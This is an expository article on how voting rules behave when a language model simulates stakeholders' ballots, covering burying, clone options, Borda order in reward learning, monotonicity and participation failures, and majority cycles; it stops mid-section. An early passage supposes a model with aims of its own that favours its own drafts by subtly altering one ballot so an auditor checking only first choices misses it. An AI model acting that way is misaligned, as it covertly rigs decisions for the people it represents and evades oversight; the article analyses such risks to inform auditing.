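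A prompt can also ask the model to get the best result for a shopkeeper instead of predicting the shopkeeper's ranking, and the correct answer may then be a false ranking. In the three-ballot example, a model that acted for the first stakeholder and knew the other ballots should report ACDB. An operator who gives this instruction for every stakeholder risks the result in the four-ballot example, where everyone buries the rival and the group gets a plan that all of them rank third. The risk may be greater when one model plays all the stakeholders, since it is likely to reason the same way each time.

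The model could also have aims of its own, such as favouring drafts that it wrote. If it fills in every ballot, it has the power of a coalition of all the voters and can elect any option by ranking it first on all of them. A less conspicuous change may be enough. In the three-ballot example, the model needs to change only one ballot, and that ballot still ranks the stakeholder's true favourite first, so an auditor who checked only first choices would miss the change.

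The Borda count can be manipulated, but nobody has a motive to do so if no participant, operator or model has a stake in the result. A model may still report ACDB for someone whose true ranking is ABCD because it predicted badly, and this error has the same effect on the result as a deliberate lie. More accurate prediction would reduce such errors, but it would not stop an operator who wants a particular result.

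### How well the usual protections work

Borda is said to have answered the complaint about burying by remarking that his scheme was intended only for honest men, but the evidence is second-hand. A Mathematical Association of America (MAA) article on French voting theory describes the remark as famously reported and cites a 1919 book by Mascart, published 120 years after Borda's death. Fichot (1933), in a speech published as *Cérémonie du deuxième centenaire de la naissance du chevalier Charles de Borda*, has him say that the method was valid ("valable") only for honest people. *La pensée politique francophone*, a set of university lecture slides, has him say that it was made ("fait") only for them. Neither the speech nor the slides give a source, so both the remark and its wording are uncertain.

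There is better evidence that real voters buried rivals. According to the MAA article, France's National Institute began using the Borda count to elect members in 1795, on the recommendation of the historian Pierre Daunou. Daunou later turned against it, and the lecture slides quote his observation that electors at the Institute were deliberately putting the strongest competitors at the end of their lists. A model that only predicts rankings would not do this by itself, but its rankings could have the same effect if participants or the operator gave it misleading text.

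Computational difficulty does little to protect a Borda count from manipulation by a single voter. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that a voter who knows the other ballots can use a simple procedure to find a successful manipulation whenever one exists. The voter ranks the favoured option first, then fills each remaining place with an option whose total will stay below the favourite's. In the three-ballot example, the other two ballots give A 4 points, B 6, and C and D 1 each. Ranking A first brings it to 7 points. The voter must then rank B last, because one more point would tie it with A, and can put C and D in the middle places.

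Coalitions face a harder problem, because they must divide points among the rivals so that none of them overtakes the favoured option when the coalition's ballots are added up. In 2011, researchers proved that this problem is NP-hard for the Borda count even with two manipulators, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In small cases, a program can easily check every combination of ballots. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so a coalition of two has 576 combinations to try and a coalition of three has 13,824. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a program checks every ballot that one voter could cast, to tell whether a model has found the best one. With 32 drafts there are about 10³⁵ possible rankings, too many to check. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and an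 operator needs only one combination that works, so they may still find one quickly.

Burying can backfire when the voter doesn't know the other ballots. Suppose the first stakeholder's true ranking is still ABCD, but the other two ballots are BCAD and CBAD. If the first stakeholder reports truthfully, B wins with 7 points to C's 6 and A's 5. If it reports ACDB, C wins with 7 points to 5 each for A and B, so the stakeholder gets its third choice instead of its second. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* that, under many voting rules, a voter cannot be sure a lie is safe without knowing a significant share of the other votes.

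An operator who can see every ballot before announcing a result can calculate which change would alter the winner, try a new description and discard it if it fails. Participants in the Habermas Machine are more like ordinary voters, because they do not interact directly and they write their opinions before the drafts exist. They have more information in the critique round, after seeing the winning statement. A participant with access to the same models could also test different paragraphs in private, but would still have to guess what the others had written.

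The size of the panel affects how much a lie can achieve. Berker and colleagues measure this by the number of extra copies of a voter's truthful ballot needed, in the worst case, to get a result at least as good as the voter's best lie would. For a Borda count with k options, that number is k − 2. A ballot that truthfully ranks A just above B gives A a one-point lead over B, and ranking B last can raise this to k − 1 points, a gain of k − 2. Each truthful copy adds at least one point to the lead. In the three-ballot example, k − 2 is two, and two more ABCD ballots would let A win by 13 to 12.

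In an instant runoff with n voters, matching the effect of one lie may require n − 1 truthful ballots. With 1,000 voters and five candidates, that is 999 ballots, whereas three are enough to match any lie under the Borda count. These numbers measure how powerful a lie can be, which is separate from how often lying helps the voter. *Towards less manipulable voting systems* examines that frequency and finds the Borda count particularly manipulable and instant runoff resistant.

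Berker and colleagues' comparison favours the Borda count when voters greatly outnumber options, but simulated votes often have few stakeholders choosing among many drafts. With five stakeholders and 32 drafts, one false ballot can have the same effect as up to 30 truthful ones under the Borda count. The maximum is four under instant runoff and two under plurality voting, which counts only first choices.

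## What adding copies of an option does to the result

Burying works because it puts other options between two rivals. Adding options to the list can have the same effect even when every ballot is truthful. In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman studied clones, a set of options that every ballot ranks consecutively, though not necessarily in the same order. A voting rule is independent of clones if deleting one of them never changes whether some member of the set wins or whether any particular outside option wins, though it may change which clone wins.

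The Borda count fails this test on the five ballots used earlier, three ABC and two BCA. B and C are next to each other on all five, so C could be a rewording of B. B beats A by 7 points to 6 with C on the list, but A beats B by 3 to 2 once C is removed.

### How copies change a Borda count

Suppose x ballots rank B above A and y ballots rank A above B. With only these two options, B's lead is x − y points. A copy of B placed directly below it gives B an extra point on every ballot, but gives A an extra point only on the y ballots that rank A above B. Each copy therefore adds x to B's lead, so with m copies the lead is x − y + mx. In the five-ballot example, the lead is −1 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 3 with two.

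Even an unpopular plan can win this way. If four stakeholders in ten prefer B to A, one copy of B is enough for B to beat A. If only one in ten does, B needs nine copies. The same calculation applies to B's other rivals, so B will win with enough copies unless every stakeholder prefers the same rival to B.

This assumes that every ballot puts the original above its copies. If one of the five ballots put C above B, A and B would tie on 6 points, and if two did, A would win. *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) assumes that voters order clones at random, because a manipulator usually cannot control that order. If each of the five stakeholders tossed a coin to order B and C, B or C would win outright only one time in 16 and would tie with A five times in 16. Simulated stakeholders may order copies less randomly, since the same model fills in every ballot and may rank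 the tidier wording higher whichever stakeholder it simulates.

Copying a third option can change the winner even if voters are indifferent between the copies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three options, here called X, Y and Z. In it, 40% of the population tends to rank them XYZ, 30% ZXY and 30% YZX, with some randomness in each comparison. The table shows how often each option beats each of the others. An option counts as winning half its comparisons with itself, and its Borda score is the sum of its win rates.

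| Option | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Score | Score after copying Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Y | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

X leads Y by 0.09 before Z is copied. The second Z adds 0.64 to Y's score and only 0.45 to X's, so Y moves ahead by 0.10. Only Z was copied, and it does not win.

### Rules that resist copies

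Under plurality voting, copies can hurt the option they resemble. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Under the Borda count, a plan with many near-duplicates may instead gain from them, so an operator who knew only about vote-splitting might wrongly think the plan was at a disadvantage.

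Instant runoff is independent of exact clones because when it eliminates one version of a plan, that version's ballots pass to another remaining version. The last version left therefore holds all the first places that a single version would have had. The Schulze method is also independent of clones because a clone has the same head-to-head results against non-clone options as the original, so a chain of victories through the clone is no stronger than one through the original. On the five ballots, both rules elect A with or without C.

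A voting rule that satisfies independence of clones can still elect a version of a plan that most voters rank below another version. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two clones, P and Q, and two other options, R and S. Three ballots rank them PQRS, two QPRS, four RSQP and three SQPR. Instant runoff eliminates Q first, because it has only two first places, and then elects P, although nine of the twelve ballots rank Q above P.

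A stronger condition, composition consistency, rules this out. It requires a voting rule to give the same result as a two-stage vote that first treats each group of clones as one option, then chooses among the members of the winning group. In the twelve-ballot example, a two-stage instant runoff would choose the P–Q group and then Q. The Schulze method also violates the condition. On another profile, it declares two clones tied although eight of the fifteen ballots prefer one to the other. This could matter for machine-written plans, since two versions may differ only in a clause that most stakeholders care about.

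Berker and colleagues also show how to convert any rule that treats all options alike into a composition-consistent one by running it in stages on groups of clones. A Borda count run this way would elect A on the five ballots, because A beats the B–C group by 3 to 2. The conversion can make a monotonic rule non-monotonic, because moving an option up on one ballot may break up a group of clones and so change the stages.

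### Deliberate and accidental copies

Tideman's example of deliberate copying is his own run for class treasurer at age 12. He was running against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Voting theorists call this strategic nomination, which means trying to change the result by changing the list of options.

Cloning an option requires no false ballots. Elkind and colleagues point out that a copy is also more predictable than a new candidate, because the manipulator already knows roughly where voters will rank it. They doubt that cloning is always practical in political elections, where recruiting a suitable candidate may be hard. They think it is practical when software agents vote on a joint plan, since the agents can easily produce minor variations.

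In a simulated vote, whoever writes the drafting prompt controls which options are nominated. An operator who wanted B to win a Borda count could ask the model for five variations on B and one version of each other option. An auditor who checked every ballot against its stakeholder's description would find nothing wrong, because the interference happened before the vote.

The drafting model can also cause the problem by accident, because language models often repeat themselves. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured this on 100 open-ended questions by comparing the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 81% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. Drafting with several models may not help much, since average similarity between answers from different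 models ranged from 71% to 82%.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analyzes about 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models and concludes that models can write varied texts but tend not to. Their output came closer to human diversity when the prompt was rare or unusual, so the paper recommends explicitly asking for unique content. A drafting prompt that requires each plan to take a different approach may therefore reduce copying before the vote.

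These measurements show how often texts resemble each other, but not how often they are clones, because that depends on the ballots. Two transit plans could share nearly all their wording and still be at opposite ends of a commuter's ranking because one doubles the fare.

### Why reward learning follows the Borda order

Copies can have the same effect when a developer trains a reward model on pairwise comparisons and never holds an explicit vote. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula. If texts y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the formula gives the probability that a judge prefers y to z as

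P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger lead for y brings it closer to one. Training looks for the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. As Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, the resulting scores put the texts in Borda order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof, which has three steps:

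1. Define a text's Borda score as its average win rate against rivals drawn at random, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.
2. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to r(y) cannot improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average win rate the formula predicts for y must equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
3. The predicted average is the mean of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) over all rivals z. It rises with r(y), and it is the same function for every text. A text with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r.

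The proof assumes unlimited data, unrestricted scores and finite best-fitting scores. The last assumption fails if, for example, one text wins every comparison, but a penalty on large scores fixes this without changing the order. A real reward model is trained on limited data and computes all its scores from shared parameters, so its ranking may differ from the Borda order.

The five ballots show how this can reverse a majority. Suppose one of the five stakeholders, chosen at random, makes each comparison. A then beats B and C in 60% of comparisons each, and B always beats C. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three rates. The best-fitting scores predict that B beats A about 58% of the time, so the reward model scores B above A.

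Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this case with colours. In their population, three people rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. They drew 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When blue and red were the only options, the model trained with standard reward learning nearly always chose blue, the majority's favourite. When they added green, it nearly always chose red. They call green an irrelevant alternative, but it is also a clone of red, because everyone ranks it just below red.

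They also trained a model to approximate a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to options so that no other assignment beats it on average in head-to-head votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. The model chose blue with a probability close to one whether or not green was included.

### When a model makes the comparisons

The proof does not depend on who makes the comparisons. If a language model judges texts on behalf of several stakeholders, and the training data omit which stakeholder it was simulating, the reward model learns the Borda order of their simulated preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. The criterion for a judgment can also be hidden context, as in an Anthropic dataset that combines comparisons based on helpfulness with others based on harmlessness. A model that judges by different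 criteria in different prompts could therefore act as several voters, even without stakeholder descriptions.

Collecting more comparisons does not solve the problem. An operator can easily have a model judge every pair many times, but this only brings the data closer to what the proof assumes. If all the answers come from one judge whose choices fit a single set of Bradley–Terry scores, training recovers the order of those scores however many copies there are. Copies can change the order when the data combine judges or criteria that disagree.

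Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model as both writer and judge. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and then compare pairs of them while playing three types of visitor:

| Share of visitors | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
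| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

These are the preferences from the earlier example, with romance as X, art as Y and food as Z. For each comparison, the researchers drew two topics at random, generated a new description for each, and drew a visitor to choose between them. They collected 1,000 comparisons this way, then another 1,000 with "restaurants" added as a fourth topic, an approximate copy of food. The visitor descriptions stayed the same. Finally, they trained small neural networks to predict rewards from the texts' embeddings, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

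With the original three topics, standard training gave romance the highest average reward. With restaurants added, art came first, as the theory predicts. The experiment shows that a copied topic can change which topic comes first when models write and judge the texts, even though each text appeared in only one comparison. But the researchers chose the visitors' tastes to produce this change, and they say the result does not show how often copies cause problems in practice.

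### Weighting texts by how unusual they are

One remedy is to weight each text by the share of the space of possible texts that lies closer to it than to any other text on the list. Near-copies then split one region between them. In a two-dimensional illustration, texts at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third text gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42 and leaves the other two with 0.34 and 0.24. Training counts each comparison in proportion to the weights of the two texts, so beating a group of copies counts for little more than beating one text.

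Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighting makes training robust to approximate clones. For any tolerance, however small, adding a text close enough to an existing one changes each existing reward by at most that tolerance, and the rewards of the two similar texts differ by at most the same amount. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method's average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same when the researchers added restaurants.

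The proof assumes that each judge's preferences change gradually with the text, so that two near-copies each win about half of their comparisons with each other. Ranked ballots can violate this assumption because they force every stakeholder to put one wording first, and this remedy can fail if stakeholders consistently prefer the same wording. In the five-ballot example, if A has a weight of one half and B and C have a quarter each, A's weighted win rate is 0.55. B still wins with 0.575, because it beats C on every ballot. If B and C split their comparisons evenly, B's rate would be 0.45 and A would win.

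The weights also depend on how the operator measures distance and defines the space of possible texts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as changing the designer's task from finding duplicates to deciding when two answers count as close. For the transit plans, a distance measure based mainly on wording could treat a plan and its double-fare version as copies.

### Merging drafts that are almost the same

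A simpler remedy is to merge duplicates before the vote, but similarity has no natural cut-off. The first draft may resemble the second, and the second the third, while the first and third are clearly different plans. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) groups items by similarity at a range of cut-offs and combines the resulting weights. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) shows that some reasonable requirements for such weights conflict. A strong form of protection against clones can require very different weights for texts in two nearly identical sets.

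Merging also requires the operator to choose which version to keep. If it keeps the first one it finds, it may discard the version that stakeholders prefer. It could avoid this by holding a vote within each group, in line with composition consistency, but the result would still depend on how it groups the options.

Switching to instant runoff or the Schulze method avoids measuring similarity between texts, but the guarantees for these methods cover only exact clones, which every ballot must rank next to each other. Real rewordings may not qualify, because a single ballot that ranks another plan between them is enough to rule them out. Suppose nine stakeholders rank A, B and a rewording of B called D. Four ballots are ABD, three DBA, one BDA and one BAD. Only the BAD ballot ranks A between B and D. Without D, B beats A by 5 to 4. With D included, instant runoff eliminates B first, the BAD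 ballot passes to A, and A beats D by 5 to 4. The Schulze method still elects B here, because B beats both A and D head to head.

In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) gives two measures of how close two options are to being clones. One is the share of ballots that do not rank them next to each other. The other is the average number of swaps between neighbouring options needed per ballot to bring the two together. The measures can disagree. In an example with ten voters and 100 options, only one ballot separates a pair, but it places them so far apart that the average is 9.8 swaps.

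With four or more options, neither instant runoff nor the Schulze method is independent of approximate clones in general, however close the clones are to exact. Similarly, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, exact copies do not change maximal lotteries, but even an extremely close approximate copy can.

These results concern the worst case, and voting rules do better on real votes. Delemazure examined local elections in Scotland, votes in mini-jury deliberations and rankings by figure-skating judges. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the result, especially under rules that are independent of exact clones. This supports choosing such a rule when near-copies are likely, but none of the voters were language models.

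An operator can look for near-clones in the ballots. Delemazure proves that, with k options, the average pair has another option ranked between them on a share (k − 2)/k of ballots, whatever the rankings. With 32 drafts, that share is about 94%, so a pair separated on only 10% of ballots stands out. The operator can then remove one of the two from the ballots and recount. If a different plan wins, the result depended on having both versions on the list.

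## When extra support makes an option lose

Under some voting rules, an option can lose because stakeholders rank it higher. A rule is monotonic if moving the winner up on some ballots, with nothing else changed, never makes it lose.

The Borda count is monotonic. Moving the winner up j places on a ballot gives it j more points and takes one point from each option it passes, so its lead over every rival grows. Stakeholder weights change the size of these gains but not their direction.

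The Schulze method is monotonic too. Moving the winner up can only strengthen its victories and weaken its defeats, and does not change the results between other options. The winner's chains of victories to its rivals therefore get no weaker, and their chains to it get no stronger.

### How elimination rounds cause the failure

Instant runoff is not monotonic, which means that an option can lose because some voters ranked it higher. Suppose 17 stakeholders rank three plans, with six voting ABC, two BAC, four BCA and five CAB. C has five first places against six each for A and B, so it is eliminated. Its ballots pass to A, which beats B by 11 to 6. Now suppose the two BAC stakeholders move A to the top. B then has only four first places and is eliminated instead of C. Its ballots pass to C, which beats A by 9 to 8.

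Extra support can still make an option lose when each round counts Borda points. Elimination by Borda score, also called the Baldwin rule, removes the option with the lowest total, scores the rest again and repeats. The table shows the results for another 17 ballots, before and after three stakeholders switch from BAC to ABC.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Removed first | Final round | Plain Borda winner |
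|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ABC, 3 BAC, 4 BCA, 6 CAB | 17 | 18 | 16 | C | A beats B, 10 to 7 | B |
| 7 ABC, 4 BCA, 6 CAB | 20 | 15 | 16 | B | C beats A, 10 to 7 | A |

When A gains support, the winner under the plain Borda count changes from B to A, as it should. Under elimination by Borda score, the winner changes from A to C, although no stakeholder has ranked C higher.

In both examples, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so A wins if C goes out first and loses if B does. C starts only narrowly behind B. Moving A above B on a few ballots takes support from B but not from C, which is enough to make B go out first.

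With three options, every other points scale has the same problem. Suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second place s points and a last place nothing, with s between 0 and 1. B loses 1 − s points when A moves past it into first place, and s points when A moves past it from last place into second. These losses can't both be zero. The starting position can be built from equal numbers of ABC, BCA and CAB ballots, which give a majority cycle and a three-way tie on any scale. A few more ballots can then put C just below B.

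In 1973, John H. Smith showed that extra support can make an option lose under a whole class of rules that eliminate options by score, as Felsenthal and Nurmi recount in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules*. *Eliminating the Weakest Link*, a 2012 paper on such rules, states that the plain Borda count is monotonic but its elimination versions are not.

### What elimination by Borda score offers in return

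Unlike the plain Borda count, elimination by Borda score always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. A Condorcet winner ranks above each rival on more than half the ballots, so its Borda total is always above average and it is never eliminated as the lowest scorer. According to *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026), Smith also showed that elimination guarantees this only with Borda's points scale.

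The guarantee also limits the monotonicity failure, because a Condorcet winner that moves up on some ballots is still the Condorcet winner and still wins. Felsenthal and Nurmi conclude that elimination by Borda score can violate monotonicity only in profiles without a Condorcet winner. An operator who has the ballots can check whether the winner is a Condorcet winner by comparing it with each rival head to head.

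A different cut-off helps when there are three options. Edward Nanson's rule, from the 1880s, removes every option whose Borda total is at or below the average, then scores the rest again. Felsenthal and Nurmi prove that it is monotonic with three options. On the 17 ballots in the table, the average is 17, so the rule removes A and C, and B wins. After the three stakeholders switch to ABC, only A is above average, and A wins. Some descriptions of the rule remove only options below the average, in which case A would survive the first count and win. An operator therefore needs to specify whether to remove an option exactly at the average.

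With four options, extra support can also make an option lose under Nanson's rule. Felsenthal and Nurmi give an example with 43 ballots: nine ABDC, five ACBD, two ACDB, five BACD, nine BDCA and thirteen CADB. The totals are A 84, B 65, C 67 and D 42, so only D falls below the average of 64.5 and is eliminated. In the second count A has 50 points, C 42 and B 37, and A wins as the only option above the average of 43. If the five BACD voters move A into first place and vote ABCD, B's first total falls to 60 and B is eliminated with D. A then faces C alone and loses by 22 to 21.

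Opinions differ on how much this failure matters. Felsenthal and Nurmi consider it the most serious defect a voting procedure can have, perhaps serious enough to rule a procedure out. In a public election, part of the harm is that candidates can't be sure that gaining support will help them. No one campaigns for the votes of simulated stakeholders, but an operator may correct their ballots. If the operator finds that the model underrated plan A for one group and fixes the error, the correction should not make A lose.

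### Systems that drop options and score again

Some systems that write their own options, such as Lark, by Tanugula and colleagues, score the options, drop the weakest and score again. Smith's theorem suggests that extra support can make an option lose in such systems, which cannot happen under the Borda count. This is an inference, since the theorem concerns fixed options and fixed ballots.

The inference is safest when the surviving texts stay the same. A system that drops the lowest-scoring of three drafts and recounts the same ballots uses elimination by Borda score, so the 17-ballot example applies to it exactly. Asking the model for new ballots makes no difference if it ranks the survivors in the same order as before.

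The failure comes from the second count. Removing an option also removes the head-to-head wins that the remaining options had over it. In the first row of the table, B ranks above C on 11 ballots and A ranks above C on seven, so removing C turns B's 18 to 17 lead over A into a 7 to 10 loss. A system that scores once and chooses the highest total has no second count, so it keeps the Borda count's guarantee that extra support cannot make an option lose.

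The subtraction also means that an auditor would need the ballots themselves to check a result, because the published totals are not enough. Goto and Nakada show this with two sets of three ballots. In the first, two ballots are ABC and one is BCA. In the second, one is ACB and two are BAC. Both sets give A and B 4 points each and C 1 point, but once C is removed, A wins the first 2 to 1 and B wins the second 2 to 1.

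Rewriting the surviving plans between rounds weakens the inference. In the second row of the table, A loses because C beats it in the final round. If a model rewrites both plans before that round, the stakeholders rank two new texts, and the new A may beat the new C. The theorem does not determine which of them wins. Extra support for A in the first round can still change which rival it meets later, and an eliminated plan can no longer be improved. An operator could test whether this matters in practice by moving A up on a few first-round ballots and running the remaining rounds from both the original and the changed ballots. Each version would need many runs because the rewrites vary.

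### Adding stakeholders to the panel

Support can also grow because new stakeholders join. Under the Borda count, a new ballot gives more points to the options it ranks higher, so it can change the winner only to an option it ranks above the old one. Voting theorists call this property participation, because a voter never gets a worse result by casting an honest ballot than by not voting. They call a failure of participation the no-show paradox.

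Elimination by Borda score lacks this property. In another of Felsenthal and Nurmi's examples, five ballots are ABC, four BCA and four CAB. The totals are A 14, B 13 and C 12, so C is eliminated and A beats B by 9 to 4. Then two voters who rank ACB join. The totals become A 18, B 13 and C 14, so B is eliminated and C beats A by 8 to 7. Voting gets the two newcomers their second choice instead of their first. Doubling a stakeholder's weight has the same effect as adding a second copy of its ballot, so giving more weight to A's supporters can also make A lose.

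Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options and enough voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner violates participation in some profile. His proof needed 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) lowers the number to 12 with a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For four options and at most 11 voters, the program found a rule that meets both requirements, but the rule is a long look-up table. The Chicago simulation, with 77 communities and 27 policies, is far beyond these limits.

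A voting rule can meet both requirements when there are only three options. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) recommends maximin, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, but warns that its arguments do not extend to four options.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, is monotonic but can still fail in this way. Suppose 22 stakeholders rank four statements: two ABDC, six ADBC, seven CBAD, four DBCA and three DCAB. A wins. Its strongest chain of victories to B runs through D, with links of 15 and 13, and has strength 13 because the weaker link sets the strength. B's strongest chain to A runs through C, with links of 12 and 14, so it has strength 12. A's strongest chains to C and D each have strength 15, against 14 for the chains back to A.

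Two more stakeholders then join, and both rank the statements ABCD. Because they put B above C, B's victory over C rises from 12 to 14, and B's strongest chain to A now has strength 14. A's strongest chain to B still has strength 13, so B moves ahead of A. B is also ahead of C and D by 14 to 13, so it becomes the winner. On the same ballots, the plain Borda winner instead changes from D to A, the new stakeholders' first choice.

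An operator who uses the Borda count and adds a group to make a panel more representative can tell that group that its ballot did not change the result to one it likes less. Under the Schulze method or an elimination rule, that may be false. The Borda guarantee holds only if the operator keeps the old ballots. If the model generates every ballot again when the panel grows, the winner may change simply because the old stakeholders' rankings came out differently.

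Merging whole panels can cause a similar problem. Goto and Nakada take a panel of six, with three ABC ballots, one CAB and two BCA, for which elimination by Borda score elects A. They add a panel of 12, split equally between BAC, CBA and ACB, which gives every option the same Borda total. The combined panel eliminates C and then elects B, because the second panel prefers B to A by 8 to 4. Under the plain Borda count, adding a panel with equal totals doesn't change the result, because every option gains the same number of points.

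### How often these failures occur

The usual estimates assume three options, a very large electorate, and an equal chance of every possible division of voters among the six rankings. Smaoui, Lepelley and Moyouwou (2016) derived figures for monotonicity paradoxes under these assumptions in *Borda elimination rule and monotonicity paradoxes in three-candidate elections*, and Felsenthal and Nurmi presented them alongside earlier figures for the no-show paradox. With three options, plurality with a runoff between the top two is the same as instant runoff.

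| Rule, with three options | Profiles open to a monotonicity failure | Profiles open to a no-show paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination by Borda score | 4.40% | 2.43% |
| Plurality with runoff | 5.74% | 4.08% |
| Elimination of the option with most last places | 11.65% | 4.25% |

The monotonicity column also includes the reverse failure, in which an option wins because it moves down on some ballots. Each percentage is the share of profiles in which some change would cause a failure, whether or not anyone would make that change.

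The 4.40% for elimination by Borda score comes entirely from profiles without a Condorcet winner. Under the same assumption, these make up 6.25% of all profiles, so about 70% of them are vulnerable. The other 93.75% have a Condorcet winner and are safe. The overall figure would therefore understate the risk for an operator whose stakeholders often produce majority cycles.

Adding ballots that rank an option last can also make it win. Under the same assumption, *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) finds that this can happen in one in six of the profiles where no candidate has a majority of first places. Those profiles make up 7/16 of the total, so it can happen in about 7.3% of all profiles.

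Real elections show lower rates. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, searched the ballots of 1,079 Scottish elections, nearly all of which used the multi-seat version of instant runoff. In 23 of them (2.1%), a winner could have lost by moving up on some ballots. In 39 (3.6%), a loser would have won if some voters who preferred it to a winner had not voted. They also cite a survey of American instant runoffs that went to at least a second round, which found rates of 2.2% and 0.5%.

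One of the Scottish cases was a 2017 by-election in Perth. After three weaker candidates were eliminated, Barrett had 1,733 votes, Coates 1,762 and Leitch 1,883. Barrett was eliminated next, and Coates beat Leitch. If 151 people who voted only for Leitch had instead ranked Coates first and Leitch second, Leitch would have been eliminated by one vote, and Coates would have lost to Barrett despite the extra votes. As in the 17-ballot examples, the order of elimination decided the result.

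These rates may not carry over to simulated votes, because none come from ballots written by a language model and most theoretical work stops at three options. Felsenthal and Nurmi knew of no estimates for elimination by Borda score or Nanson's rule with more than three options. For instant runoff, McCune and Graham-Squire cite a model that uses a broader definition of monotonicity, in which the share of vulnerable elections approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. This is a reason for caution with 32 drafts. Failures can also occur in small panels, and Felsenthal and Nurmi give examples with only 11 to 13 voters.

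### Improving a text is not the same as moving it up

Monotonicity concerns what happens when an option moves up on some ballots and nothing else changes. No theorem about voting rules guarantees that improving a plan's text will make it rank higher, because the rule only receives the ballots, and the revision affects how the model fills them in.

A revision can please some stakeholders and put off others. Adding a bus lane to a transport plan may move the plan up the commuter's ballot and down the shopkeeper's. A model may also respond more to the length or tone of the new text than to its content.

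A revised plan can lose even if it keeps its place on every ballot. Take the five ballots used earlier, three ABC and two BCA, on which B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. The operator improves B and asks for new rankings. B stays first on two ballots and second on three, but the new text leads the model to rank A above C on the two BCA ballots. A now wins by 8 points to 7. The Borda count has not violated monotonicity, because B did not move up and the order of A and C changed.

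To find out whether a revision helped, an operator can ask each stakeholder to compare the old and new versions directly. Including both in the main vote would be a poor test under the Borda count because the two versions are near-copies.

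## Majority cycles between voters and circular judgments within one model

Under elimination by Borda score, extra support can make an option lose only when the ballots have no Condorcet winner, so the risk depends on how often majorities contradict one another. The smallest example is the three ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, which form a majority cycle and give every option a Borda total of 3. Instant runoff and the Schulze method also end in a three-way tie, so only a tie-break can produce a winner.

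Ballots that differ in this way are enough to produce this cycle, so a better model would not remove it if the people it represents really disagree like this.

### How often majorities form a cycle

Three random ballots on three options can come out in 216 equally likely ways, and 12 of them (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. With many random ballots, the figure rises to about 8.8%. A ballot that ranks A first helps A against both B and C, so A's leads over the two are correlated, with a coefficient of 1/3. In a large electorate, the chance that A beats both is therefore

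1/4 + arcsin(1/3) / 2π ≈ 0.304.

B and C have the same chance as A of being the Condorcet winner, so there is a Condorcet winner 91.2% of the time and a majority cycle the other 8.8%. The earlier estimates of monotonicity failures used a cycle rate of 6.25% because they treated every division of voters among the six rankings as equally likely, which makes lopsided electorates more common.

A Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of options grows. By the same kind of calculation, a large random electorate has no Condorcet winner about 17.5% of the time with four options and about 78% of the time with 32.

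Cycles among the leading candidates are rare in human elections, where voters do not fill in ballots at random. One occurred in the 2021 Minneapolis City Council election in Ward 2.

Ballots written by a single model should produce fewer cycles than random ballots, because the model's tendencies influence all of them. Suppose each of three stakeholders has a 50% chance of receiving the model's default ranking of three plans and otherwise receives a random ranking. The chance of a cycle is then 2.8%, compared with 5.6% if all three rankings are random. In a large panel, the chance falls almost to zero, because about 75% of ballots agree with the default ranking on any given pair of plans.

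This protection works only if the shared tendency extends to the best plans, since disagreement about the top three is enough for a cycle.

### How one judge's answers become circular

A single judge that compares plans two at a time can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, without any disagreement between stakeholders.

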